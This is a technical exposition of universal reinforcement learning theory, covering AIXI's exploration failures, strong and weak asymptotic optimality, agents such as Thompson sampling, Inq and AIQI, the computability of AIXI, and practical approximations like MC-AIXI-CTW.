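An agent with quadratic discounting never gives up on the machine permanently. After two losses, trying once more is better than never trying again from cycle 93 onwards. After three losses, this holds from cycle 468 onwards. The agent may wait longer, but it will try again, because the reward it gives up for one try becomes an ever smaller share of the value still to come. If the machine is good, the agent finds out with probability 1.

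### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI would act optimally on average in the long run in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of his proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring. If the environment later changes in a way that only the abandoned actions would reveal, AIXI never notices. Orseau's result covers every Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over computable environments, so a better universal machine wouldn't help.

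*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of an agent that stops exploring. Action 0 always yields a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always yields 0, or yields 0 before some time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the case where action 1 always yields 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each switching time i = 0, 1, 2, …. It discounts rewards geometrically with γ = 0.9.

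At time 0, trying action 1 is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing action 0, so the agent explores. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at time 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will ever pay has fallen to 1/103. Even if we assume that it would pay immediately in that case, another try is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. The same calculation applies after any failure later than time 8, so the agent makes at most ten failed attempts in total.

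If action 1 starts to yield reward just after the last of these attempts, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes this environment from one where action 1 never does. It therefore receives 1/2 per cycle forever instead of 1. The agent stops experimenting because it expects another experiment to lose more reward than it would gain. This happens even though it plans correctly and its prior isn't dogmatic, since the prior gives every starting time a reasonable weight.

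### Strong and weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter separated two things that "acting optimally in the end" could mean. After each history h that the agent actually encounters, consider the gap between the best attainable value and the value of its own policy:

V*(h) − V(π, h)

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap approaches zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over cycles 1 to n approaches zero as n grows. If there is any randomness, either kind of convergence must occur with probability 1.

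*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a bandit that illustrates the difference between the weak and strong definitions. One machine always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The agent plays the bad machine in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one in all other cycles. In the first million cycles, it makes only 20 mistakes, and the average gap is at most 0.00002. The policy therefore meets the weak definition in this environment. But it doesn't meet the strong one, because with γ = 0.95 the gap is at least 0.05 at every mistake, and the mistakes never stop.

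Both definitions are more lenient than Hutter's discounted version of self-optimisation, which requires the gap to vanish whatever actions came before, even actions the policy would never have taken. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to do well after histories that it produces.

### The impossibility theorem of 2011

Lattimore and Hutter considered all deterministic computable environments and proved three results about deterministic policies:

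1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof of the first result uses an environment with two actions, "up" and "down". "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so the best policy is to go up in every cycle. If a policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal, its value must therefore approach 1/2.

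This limits how long π can experiment. With γ = 0.95, the next six cycles hold just over a quarter of the remaining weight. Whenever π starts a run of six downs, its value is at most 3/8, because it gets nothing for the first quarter of the weight and at most 1/2 for the rest. This can happen only finitely often, so there is a cycle T after which π never goes down six times in a row.

A second environment is identical up to cycle T, and "up" still gives reward 1/2 afterwards. But the sixth consecutive "down" after cycle T gives reward 1, and so does every later "down". Since π never goes down six times in a row, it receives the same percepts as before, and its value remains at most 1/2. A policy that always goes down gets no reward for five cycles and 1 per cycle from then on, so its value is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. The gap stays above 1/4 forever, so π isn't strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

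The new environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program doesn't need to contain π, only the number T. For other discount functions, the proof is the same except that the run must be long enough to include a quarter of the remaining weight.

The second result has a shorter proof. If a policy is computable, an environment can calculate the action it will take and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The gap is then 1 in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter add that such an environment has to be roughly as complex as the policy and designed to work against it, which most real environments aren't.

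### Why looking further ahead makes it harder

The third result is surprising because the weak definition lets an agent make infinitely many mistakes. Quadratic discounting causes difficulty because the horizon equals the agent's age, so an environment can require an experiment as long as the agent's life so far and still offer enough reward to make it worthwhile.

Suppose that "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4. An agent that goes down from cycle t to cycle 2t lowers its average value over the first 2t cycles by at least 1/64. If it kept doing this, however rarely, its average would never converge to 1/2. A weakly optimal policy must therefore eventually stop making such long experiments. Lattimore and Hutter again construct an environment that changes after that point and pays 1 for "down" once the agent has gone down from some cycle t to cycle 2t. Pursuing this reward is worth at least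 5/8, and the policy gets at most 1/2, so it falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/8 in every later cycle.

With geometric discounting, the experiments that matter have a fixed length. Lattimore and Hutter used this to construct a weakly optimal agent. It plans for the first environment that fits the history, from a list of all deterministic computable environments. In cycle k, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k, tossing a coin to choose each action for about ln k cycles.

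Because the probabilities 1/k add up to infinity, the agent never stops exploring. But the bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million cycles, and a smaller share of later ones. If the agent's current model leads it to act much worse than it could, some fixed number of correct actions in a row would produce a percept that contradicts the model. If that number is ten, an agent choosing its actions by coin toss during a burst gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. It has infinitely many chances, and it has to discard only finitely many models before it reaches the true one.

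The growing horizon that helped in bandits is therefore harmful here. A slot machine's payout probability stays the same, so an older agent can learn about it from the same number of tries and, with a longer horizon, has more to gain. In the class of all computable environments, the experiments an agent needs may become longer as its horizon grows.

### Adding exploration

Other agents extend these guarantees to random environments or to other discount functions:

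| Agent | Environments | Mode of optimality | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | deterministic | weak | proved for geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | deterministic or random | weak | grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | deterministic or random | in mean | none |
| Inq | deterministic or random | strong | stays bounded |

BayesExp acts like a Bayes-optimal agent most of the time. It explores when it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. While exploring, it ignores reward and follows the policy it expects to most change its weights for the candidate environments. With a suitable prior, the total amount to learn is finite, so exploration becomes rarer.

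In another approach, *optimism*, the agent plans for the most favourable environment that still fits its history. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) introduces such an agent, which eventually acts optimally in every cycle if the class of deterministic environments is finite.

A year after Leike and Hutter showed how badly AIXI depends on its prior, Leike and colleagues presented their result on Thompson sampling as evidence that an agent using Bayesian methods can be optimal in an objective sense. Their version draws a new environment once per effective horizon. The share of the discount weight beyond this horizon shrinks to zero as the agent ages.

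Thompson sampling's expected gap provably approaches zero in every environment in the class, which is called optimality in mean. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to saying that the probability of a gap larger than any given positive size approaches zero. Optimality in mean neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. It allows infinitely many serious mistakes if their probability shrinks to zero, whereas weak optimality allows them if the share of time the agent spends making them shrinks to zero. Whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal was left open in 2016, although later papers sometimes describe it as weakly optimal.

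The agent isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to a plan. In the counterexample from Leike and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. The other starts a detour that gives no reward, but taking that action twice in a row might lead to a better one. The agent keeps drawing environments in which the detour has just become worthwhile. After the first step, it would do better to turn back, but it follows its plan and takes the second. With γ = 0.95, the gap from optimal is then at least 0.024. This happens infinitely often, although it becomes less and less likely in any given cycle.

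### When learning also limits the total loss

An agent that eventually acts optimally may have lost a lot of reward by then. Its regret after m cycles is how far its expected total undiscounted reward falls short of what the best policy would have earned from the start. Leike points out that traps such as hell rule out any guarantee of sublinear regret, which would mean that regret per cycle approaches zero.

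Leike and colleagues rule out traps by assuming that the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, if an agent follows the worst possible policy until cycle t and then switches to the best one, the value it loses from cycle t onwards by starting badly shrinks to zero as t grows. If the discount weights are also positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age, every policy that is optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret.

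Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability hard to achieve. If recovering from a mistake takes ten cycles, those cycles always have the same share of the remaining weight, so the loss doesn't shrink over time. The horizon grows too fast under quadratic discounting. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√k)/√k, which avoid both problems. Half the remaining weight then lies within about the next 140 cycles at age 10,000 and about the next 1,400 at age one million.

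Neither theorem bounds how long learning takes, and another of their examples shows that it can take very long. There are 1,001 slot machines. The first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent always plays the first machine, which gives it a regret of 10 over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling tries the other machines one after another until it finds the best one, and has a regret of about 500. In the long run it earns 0.01 more per cycle than the Bayes-optimal agent, but this doesn't make up for its early losses within a lifetime of 1,000 cycles.

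If the class contains the mixture itself, as Hutter's universal class does, a designer can make Thompson sampling behave more like the Bayes-optimal policy by giving the mixture a high prior weight. With a weight of 0.99, the agent draws the mixture 99 per cent of the time and then acts as AIXI would. Its expected reward under the prior can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the agent is still optimal in mean. But the closer the reward comes to the maximum, the less often the agent explores in ways AIXI would not.

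### A strongly optimal agent

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq's gap approaches zero with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded. The first part of the 2011 theorem seems to rule out such an agent.

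For every number n, Inq works out the n-cycle plan from which it expects to learn most. In each cycle, it may explore by taking the next action of one of these plans, including a plan it could have started a few cycles earlier. The probability of doing so is proportional to the plan's expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(n²(n + 1)), which is 1/2 for a one-cycle plan and 1/12 for a two-cycle plan. If Inq doesn't explore, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. As it learns, the expected information gain falls to zero, and so does the probability of exploring.

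Unlike Thompson sampling, Inq decides in every cycle whether to continue an exploratory plan. It seldom completes a long plan, but because it is never committed to one, its value doesn't drop whenever it begins to explore.

Unlike the agents in the 2011 theorem, Inq acts at random. The proof with "up" and "down" depends on a cycle T after which the policy never goes down six times in a row. An agent could instead go down in cycle k with probability k^(−1/6), choosing independently each time. This probability falls to 0.1 by cycle 1,000,000 and continues towards zero, so the agent's value approaches 1/2, as required. But the probability of six downs in a row starting at cycle k is about 1/k. These probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes such a run infinitely often. There is therefore no cycle T after which a reward that requires six downs in a row would stay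 out of the agent's reach.

The first part of the theorem also covers geometric discounting, which has a bounded horizon, so the bounded horizon doesn't explain why that part fails to rule out Inq. Cohen and colleagues need a bounded horizon for their own proof because Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of cycles ahead, but perhaps not for a number that grows with its age. In 2019, they tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but left the question open. Inq isn't computable, so it doesn't contradict the second part of the 2011 theorem, which they note still applies to computable policies that make random choices.

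They also tested approximate versions of the agents in mazes like the one Aslanides had used, with a single reward dispenser. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed similarly on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. The researchers think this is because Thompson sampling often assumed the dispenser was further away than the six cycles it could plan ahead, and then moved at random. The mazes contained nothing dangerous, so the agents lost only time by exploring.

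### Agents that must try everything

In a dangerous environment, the same persistence is likely to be fatal. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent will keep trying every computable policy in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing at the edge of a cliff. With probability 1, it will follow each policy there infinitely often, for any given number of cycles at a time.

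The proof resembles the one with "up" and "down". Suppose the agent jumps off the cliff only n times, and survives. There is a computable environment that behaves like the true one until the next jump and then gives the highest reward for ever. The agent would never jump again and so would miss this reward, which means it wouldn't be optimal in that environment. Cohen and colleagues assume here that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't come arbitrarily close to the maximum, since an agent that already receives almost the highest reward has no reason to look for more. They add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

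It follows that any event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000. It can survive for ever only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because people and machines that can act freely in the world usually have the means to destroy themselves. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that keep arising in a fixed share of cycles.

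"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word in some cases. As they acknowledge, a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated. A designer could also put a fence along the cliff, and the agent would lose little. But the designer would have to fence off every danger the agent could otherwise reach, including those nobody has thought of.

An agent that has fallen into a trap where every reward is 0 satisfies the definition, because the best attainable value is then also 0, the same as the agent's own. In the heaven-and-hell example, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, because only the agent's first action makes any difference. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

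### Is asymptotic optimality worth wanting?

The agent ends up acting optimally in environments where it can recover from its mistakes. With suitable discounting, its loss per cycle in these environments does not stay large, whatever prior the designer chose. It may still take far too long to learn, but an agent that gives up after two unlucky tries can lose reward forever.

Where mistakes can be irreversible, asymptotic optimality is a poor goal. The agent gets no credit for avoiding a trap and must investigate every trap in case there is something valuable inside. The goal also fits badly with discounting. An agent with γ = 0.95 cares almost only about its next 90 cycles, but it could waste its first million and still be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it is reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

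The agent Mentee is designed for a more modest goal than asymptotic optimality. It explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human, choose its actions, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to be among the candidate policies Mentee considers, and exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

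## Can the agent be computed or approximated?

AIXI can't run on any computer, because no program can calculate the mixture ξ exactly. Doing so would require knowing what every program will eventually print. Even an agent that could look up ξ would still have to run expectimax, which takes exponentially longer as the horizon grows, so faster computers would help only a little.

### The cost of expectimax

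With two actions and two percepts, each additional cycle multiplies the number of paths by four. An agent with a lifetime of 20 cycles therefore has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, paths to evaluate before its first action.

| Lifetime m | Number of paths | Time at a million paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
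| 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |

If each extra cycle multiplies the work by four, a computer a thousand times faster could look only about five cycles further ahead in the same time, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Hutter's imagined agent with a video camera has about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept, so it couldn't finish the calculation even for a single cycle.

Structure in the environment can save most of this work. In the training example, nine values were enough to cover 80 histories. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *On the Computability of AIXI* that planning in Markov decision processes can be done in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the process, but that planning in partially observable processes is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. AIXI can't use the shortcuts for Markov processes, because its mixture may depend on the whole history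 even when the true environment doesn't.

### Approaching the mixture from below

A program can approximate ξ by running all programs side by side. Whenever one of them outputs the right percepts in response to the agent's actions, the approximating program adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it approaches the true probability. But no one can tell how much is still missing at any point, because a three-bit program that has run for a year without result could still print the right percept and add 1/8.

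Planning is harder still, because it requires the probability of the next percept given the history. This is one running total divided by another, and the ratio can rise or fall as the search continues. Suppose the total is 0.20 for the history so far and 0.10 for the history followed by percept e. The estimated probability of e is 0.5. If the search finds a program with weight 0.05 that fits the history but continues differently, the estimate falls to 0.4. If it then finds another with weight 0.05 that does continue with e, the estimate returns to 0.5. The estimates converge to the correct probability, but none is guaranteed to be a lower or upper bound on it.

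### How incomputable is AIXI?

Some problems that no program can solve are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" are needed to state them.

The question "Does program p ever stop?" can be written with only one "there is", as "Is there a number n such that p stops within n steps?" We can confirm a yes by running p until it stops, but if the answer is no, we may wait for ever. Questions of this kind form the class Σ₁. Their opposites, such as "Does p run for ever?", form the class Π₁. A question that belongs to both classes is in Δ₁, and a program can always answer it and stop.

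"Does p go on printing for ever?" is harder. It means that for all n there is a number s such that p prints at least n symbols within s steps. Running p can confirm neither a yes nor a no, since a program that has printed a million symbols may never print another, and one that has been silent for a year may start again. This question belongs to Π₂, one level up. More generally, a set A belongs to Σₙ if a computable test S exists such that

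k is in A exactly when there is k₁ such that for all k₂ … S(k, k₁, …, kₙ) holds,

with n alternating conditions. Πₙ contains the complements of these sets, and Δₙ contains the sets that are in both Σₙ and Πₙ.

The class Δ₂ contains the problems that a program can solve if it may revise its answer, provided that the answers eventually settle on the right one. For a numerical problem, the answers only have to approach the right number. Computer scientists call such problems limit computable. Kolmogorov complexity is an example. The program gives no signal that its answer is final, but one can stop it at any time and use the latest answer. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be of any use as a guide for practical research.

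AIXI doesn't meet this standard if it has an infinite horizon and uses the definition of value in Hutter's book. Leike and Hutter identify two difficulties.

One difficulty is that actions may tie. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0.6. A program that approximates these values may produce estimates of 0.59 and 0.58, then 0.595 and 0.597, then 0.599 and 0.598. If it always outputs the action with the higher estimate, its answer may keep switching forever. Either action would be optimal, but no finite number of these approximations can show that the two values are equal.

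An agent can avoid this if it only has to come within some small ε of the highest value. The program keeps its current choice until another action looks better by more than ε/2. Once its estimates are accurate enough, each switch brings a real improvement, so it can switch only finitely many times. For a whole policy, the tolerance in each cycle has to be small enough that the total loss is less than ε.

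The other difficulty is that some environments stop producing percepts. Hutter's definition extends the single expectimax formula to an infinite horizon, so it counts only futures in which the percepts never end. Evaluating it, even with an allowed error of ε, requires knowing which programs print forever, which is the Π₂ question from above. The recursive value function helps because it counts each reward when the agent receives it, and a program needs only finitely many steps to produce any one reward. Discounting then lets the agent ignore rewards after some distant cycle with little loss of value.

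Leike and Hutter's results for AIXI and for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, are:

| Agent | Horizon | Definition of value | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | infinite, discounted | single formula | in Δ₄, Π₂-hard | in Δ₃, Π₂-hard |
| AIXI | fixed lifetime | single formula | in Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | in Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI | infinite, discounted | recursive | in Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | in Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
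| AIXI | fixed lifetime | recursive | in Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | in Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIμ | either | either | in Δ₂ | in Δ₁ |

The first part of each entry is an upper limit on the difficulty. "Σ₁-hard" and "Π₂-hard" are lower limits, meaning the problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₁ or Π₂, respectively. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter proved the lower limits only for particular universal machines.

With a fixed lifetime or the recursive definition, AIXI is therefore limit computable up to ε, but not computable. With an infinite horizon and the single formula, even the approximate agent isn't limit computable. The remaining entries for exact optimality place AIXI no higher than Δ₃ and show that it isn't computable, but they don't settle whether it is limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove that an exactly optimal agent with a fixed lifetime isn't limit computable if ξ is replaced by some other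 environments that may stop.

AIμ is easier, but its exact version still lies above Δ₁, so no program can compute it. If a program can only approximate the environment's probabilities, a tie between actions can again keep it from ever choosing one.

For a single fixed lifetime, such as m = 20, AIXI's policy is in one sense trivially computable, because it is a finite table and some program contains that table, although nobody knows which program. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for one program that takes any m as input and produces the right policy for it.

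Removing the programs that get stuck would make the prior for sequence prediction harder to approximate. Solomonoff's prior is limit computable, with or without rescaling. The version without the stuck programs isn't, at least for some universal machines, because constructing it requires deciding whether each program keeps producing output forever, which is a Π₂ question.

Limit computability is a weak guarantee because nobody knows how long the approximation takes. A designer who stops the program after a year gets an answer but doesn't learn how far it is from optimal.

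### AIXItl: a vote among proven programs

Hutter constructed AIXItl to remove the first obstacle entirely. Its designer sets a maximum program length l, a maximum number of steps t per cycle, and a maximum length for proofs. As we saw, each candidate program prints an action and an estimate of its value, here called its claim. In detail, the agent works like this:

1. Before its first cycle, the agent goes through all strings up to the maximum proof length. It looks for proofs that some program never claims more than its policy's true value in the mixture ξ, whatever the history.
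2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history so far, for at most t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, the agent records a claim of 0 for it.
4. It performs the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program that always claims the maximum would win every vote. Programs may claim too little, so one that always claims 0 qualifies. This depends on Hutter's assumption that rewards are never negative, since otherwise a claim of 0 could be too high. The agent needs only a guarantee that a policy's value is at least as high as the claim, so it never has to calculate ξ. A proof can provide that guarantee even when no program can compute the value.

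Each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps, because the agent runs about 2^l programs of length l for t steps each. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years for one cycle, even though 100 bits can store only about a dozen letters of text. The agent also has to do a one-time search for proofs, which takes time exponential in the maximum proof length.

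Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. But AIXItl itself takes about 2^l times as long as the programs it is compared with, so it isn't better than every agent given that much computing time. A program also needs a provable estimate of its value to enter the vote. Even a program that plays superb chess is excluded without one, and with the Gödel prior described earlier, every program is excluded.

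The word "effectively" also matters, because Hutter compares claims, not rewards. After every history, AIXItl's highest claim is at least as high as that of any program with a proof. But suppose that program P's claim in the first cycle is 10, and that it would collect 10. In the second cycle, P's claim is 0, which the rules allow, while program Q's claim is 3, which is accurate. AIXItl follows P for one cycle, switches to Q and collects about 3, although it would have collected 10 by staying with P. A program like P with accurate later claims would prevent this, but it may be too long, too slow or too hard to prove correct.

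### Context trees and sampled futures

The first well-known working approximation was MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues developed between 2009 and 2011. It replaces the universal prior, a mixture over all programs, with a mixture over context trees, and it replaces exact expectimax planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and the number of bits it uses can differ between branches. The program writes every action, observation and reward as a block of bits, and predicts the bits of each observation and reward one at a time. Actions are part of the context, but the program doesn't predict them.

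Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, averages over all such trees up to a maximum depth. For a small example, take the bits 010101010 and only two trees. One ignores the past. The other counts separately what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1. Each estimates the chance of a 1 from its counts as

(number of 1s + ½) / (number of bits + 1).

If we use the first 0 only as context, the second tree gives the other eight bits a probability 70 times as high as the first tree does. If both started with equal weights, the second tree now has 70/71 of the total. It predicts a 1 with probability 0.9 and the first tree with probability 0.5, so the weighted average is about 0.89.

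This is a smaller version of the earlier Bayesian mixture, and it likewise gives more prior weight to trees with fewer branches. The method is fast because it never lists the trees. Each node averages the probability from its own counts with the product of its two branches' probabilities. There are 458,330 trees of depth up to 5, but the program updates only six nodes after each new bit. The work per bit grows in proportion to the depth.

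To plan, the program simulates possible futures by drawing percepts from the mixture. It favors actions that did well in earlier simulations but still tries the others occasionally. It then performs the action that looks best. On a 4 × 4 grid with four moves and a horizon of 12 cycles, there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, action sequences, not counting percepts. A recent test with reduced computing time used 40 simulations per decision.

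The test problems included the grid, where the agent has to find a goal, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck in which bluffing is useful. In a third problem, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random.

This last game is a small test of planning. A win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who notices the habit can win with paper whenever the opponent is about to repeat rock. If the player moves at random in all other rounds, this opportunity comes in one round out of ten, and the average reward is 0.1. A better player chooses scissors in those other rounds. Scissors is no worse than any other move against a random opponent, and when it loses to rock, the next round is a certain win. The opportunity then comes in one round out of four, and the average reward is 0.25. An agent has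 a reason to prefer scissors only if it looks at least two cycles ahead.

According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on all three problems if it has enough computing time. This is evidence that Bayesian averaging and planning work well together, but it hardly tests Hutter's prior. A tree that uses at most the last 96 bits can't connect a lever pulled in cycle 10 with a door that opens in cycle 10,000, whereas AIXI's mixture includes programs that do.

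### AIQI: predicting returns instead of percepts

MC-AIXI-CTW spends most of its time simulating futures. In February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee published Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent that works without simulation. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents it as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimal long-run behaviour in general environments. A model-free agent doesn't predict its percepts, only how much reward it will collect after each possible action. Most practical reinforcement learning works this way, but the established optimal agents in Hutter's setting all used a model of the environment.

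AIQI's target is the return, the discounted sum of the next H rewards:

R = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·rₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

Here the last reward comes H − 1 cycles after cycle t. The agent rounds the return down to a multiple of 1/M, so it has only M possible values to predict. It predicts the return as Solomonoff did, using a weighted mixture of candidate predictors and Bayes' rule. For each action, the mixture gives a probability for every possible return. The agent performs the action with the highest average return, except that with a small probability τ it chooses an action at random.

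The agent learns a return only after it has received all H rewards. In cycle 100 with H = 10, it doesn't yet know the returns for cycles 91 to 99. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and uses them in turn. The mixture for cycle 100 has been updated with the returns from cycles 100 − N, 100 − 2N and so on, which are all known by then.

AIQI compares actions by the return it predicts if it keeps behaving as it does now. It can still correct old mistakes, even though the value of a good first move depends on the moves that follow. Once its predictions are accurate, AIQI chooses the best action in every cycle, including later ones, so its future behaviour improves and the predicted returns rise. Researchers call this kind of learning policy iteration.

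### What Kim and Lee proved

Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above 0, the designer can choose AIQI's settings so that with probability 1 its value eventually stays within ε of the best attainable from its own history. This is strong asymptotic optimality with a margin of ε. The settings have to satisfy these conditions:

- τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10.
- M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)).
- The rewards after the first H cycles carry at most a share ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight.
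- N exceeds H by at least ln(ε/5)/ln γ.

For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the agent may explore in at most one cycle in 2,000. It needs at least 2,000 levels of return and a horizon of at least 149 cycles. With a horizon of 149 cycles, it needs at least 226 mixtures.

The proof depends on AIQI's random actions. A predictor's guarantee covers only the actions that the agent takes, but AIQI takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, so a persistent error about an untried plan would eventually show up in its experience. This argument becomes very weak for long plans. With two actions and the settings above, each step of a plan may have a probability of only 1/4,000, and Kim and Lee's proof then guarantees nothing until the remaining prediction error falls below about 3 × 10⁻²⁸². The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when.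 AIQI also never stops exploring, so it keeps taking random actions even where one could be disastrous.

The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the correct predictor of the agent's returns among its candidates. Those returns depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on its mixtures, so the candidates have to describe an agent that uses those same candidates. AIXI's mixture only has to include the environment. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The solution shows that the condition can be met in theory, but it doesn't make AIQI computable.

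The discounting also has to be geometric or faster, which keeps the effective horizon bounded. Quadratic discounting, Hutter's own recommendation, doesn't qualify.

Under the same conditions, AIQI's value in the mixture ξ also eventually comes within ε of the highest possible. It then does almost as well as AIXI would from the same history, measured by AIXI's own prior, though it may have done worse up to that point.

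AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's experience. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment made up of short episodes. At the end of each episode, the agent gets a reward of 1 if all its actions were correct, 0 if it started correctly and then made a mistake, and 0.3 if it started with any other action. Suppose a teacher who starts correctly finishes correctly only 15 per cent of the time. AIQI learns from the teacher's record that the correct start brings 0.15 on average and the others 0.3, so it avoids the correct start. An agent with a model of the environment can learn from the same record that a full sequence of correct actions brings 1. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies covers such cases, so AIXI can learn from the teacher's histories if any policy can.

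Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, lies between these two agents. It learns a model of the environment and a second model of its own behaviour. It values an action by simulating itself in the modelled environment, averaging over its own likely later actions instead of searching for the best ones. According to Kim and Lee, Wyeth objected in 2025 that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. Kim and Lee add random exploration to the agent and prove, without those assumptions, that it comes within a margin of optimal that depends on the exploration rate.

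Two older methods resemble AIQI but are more limited. Compress and Control, from 2015, also predicts returns, but its analysis applies only to Markov decision processes in which the agent sees the full state. Optimal Direct Policy Search, from 2011, lists all computable policies and tests them one after another. It needs an environment that resets after each episode, so it would fail in Hutter's setting after a single irreversible mistake.

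### Small tasks and the ideal agent

Kim and Lee also built a runnable version of AIQI that uses context trees as its predictors. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs for each. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three. They published learning curves rather than a table of final scores.

The comparison favours AIQI in one respect, because it measures learning per second. AIQI chooses actions quickly, so it could run for 100,000 cycles, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for only 10,000. Hutter's claim about AIXI concerned how much an agent learns per cycle, regardless of how long it spends planning. Kim and Lee also cut the number of simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable.

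The experiment did not test the theorem either. It used 9 or 13 levels of return and horizons of 2 to 12 cycles, and it set N equal to H, although the proof requires N to be larger than H. The context trees are also not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth.

Both programs relied on an exploration rule that the ideal agent doesn't have. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW began by choosing 99.9 per cent of its actions at random, and with the decay rate that Kim and Lee used, the share was still about 95 per cent after 5,000 cycles. The theorems on dogmatic priors and on agents that stop exploring concern an agent without such a rule. If a program succeeds after acting at random for thousands of cycles, its success doesn't show whether AIXI would have tried the right actions by itself.

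The agent can also recover from mistakes in all three tasks, since losing a round of rock-paper-scissors or taking a wrong turn on the grid reduces its reward only slightly. None of the tasks contains a choice like the one between heaven and hell, so good scores are no evidence about the environments in which AIXI's guarantees fail. Poor scores would be only weak evidence against AIXI, because they could result from the trees, the small number of simulations or the short horizon.

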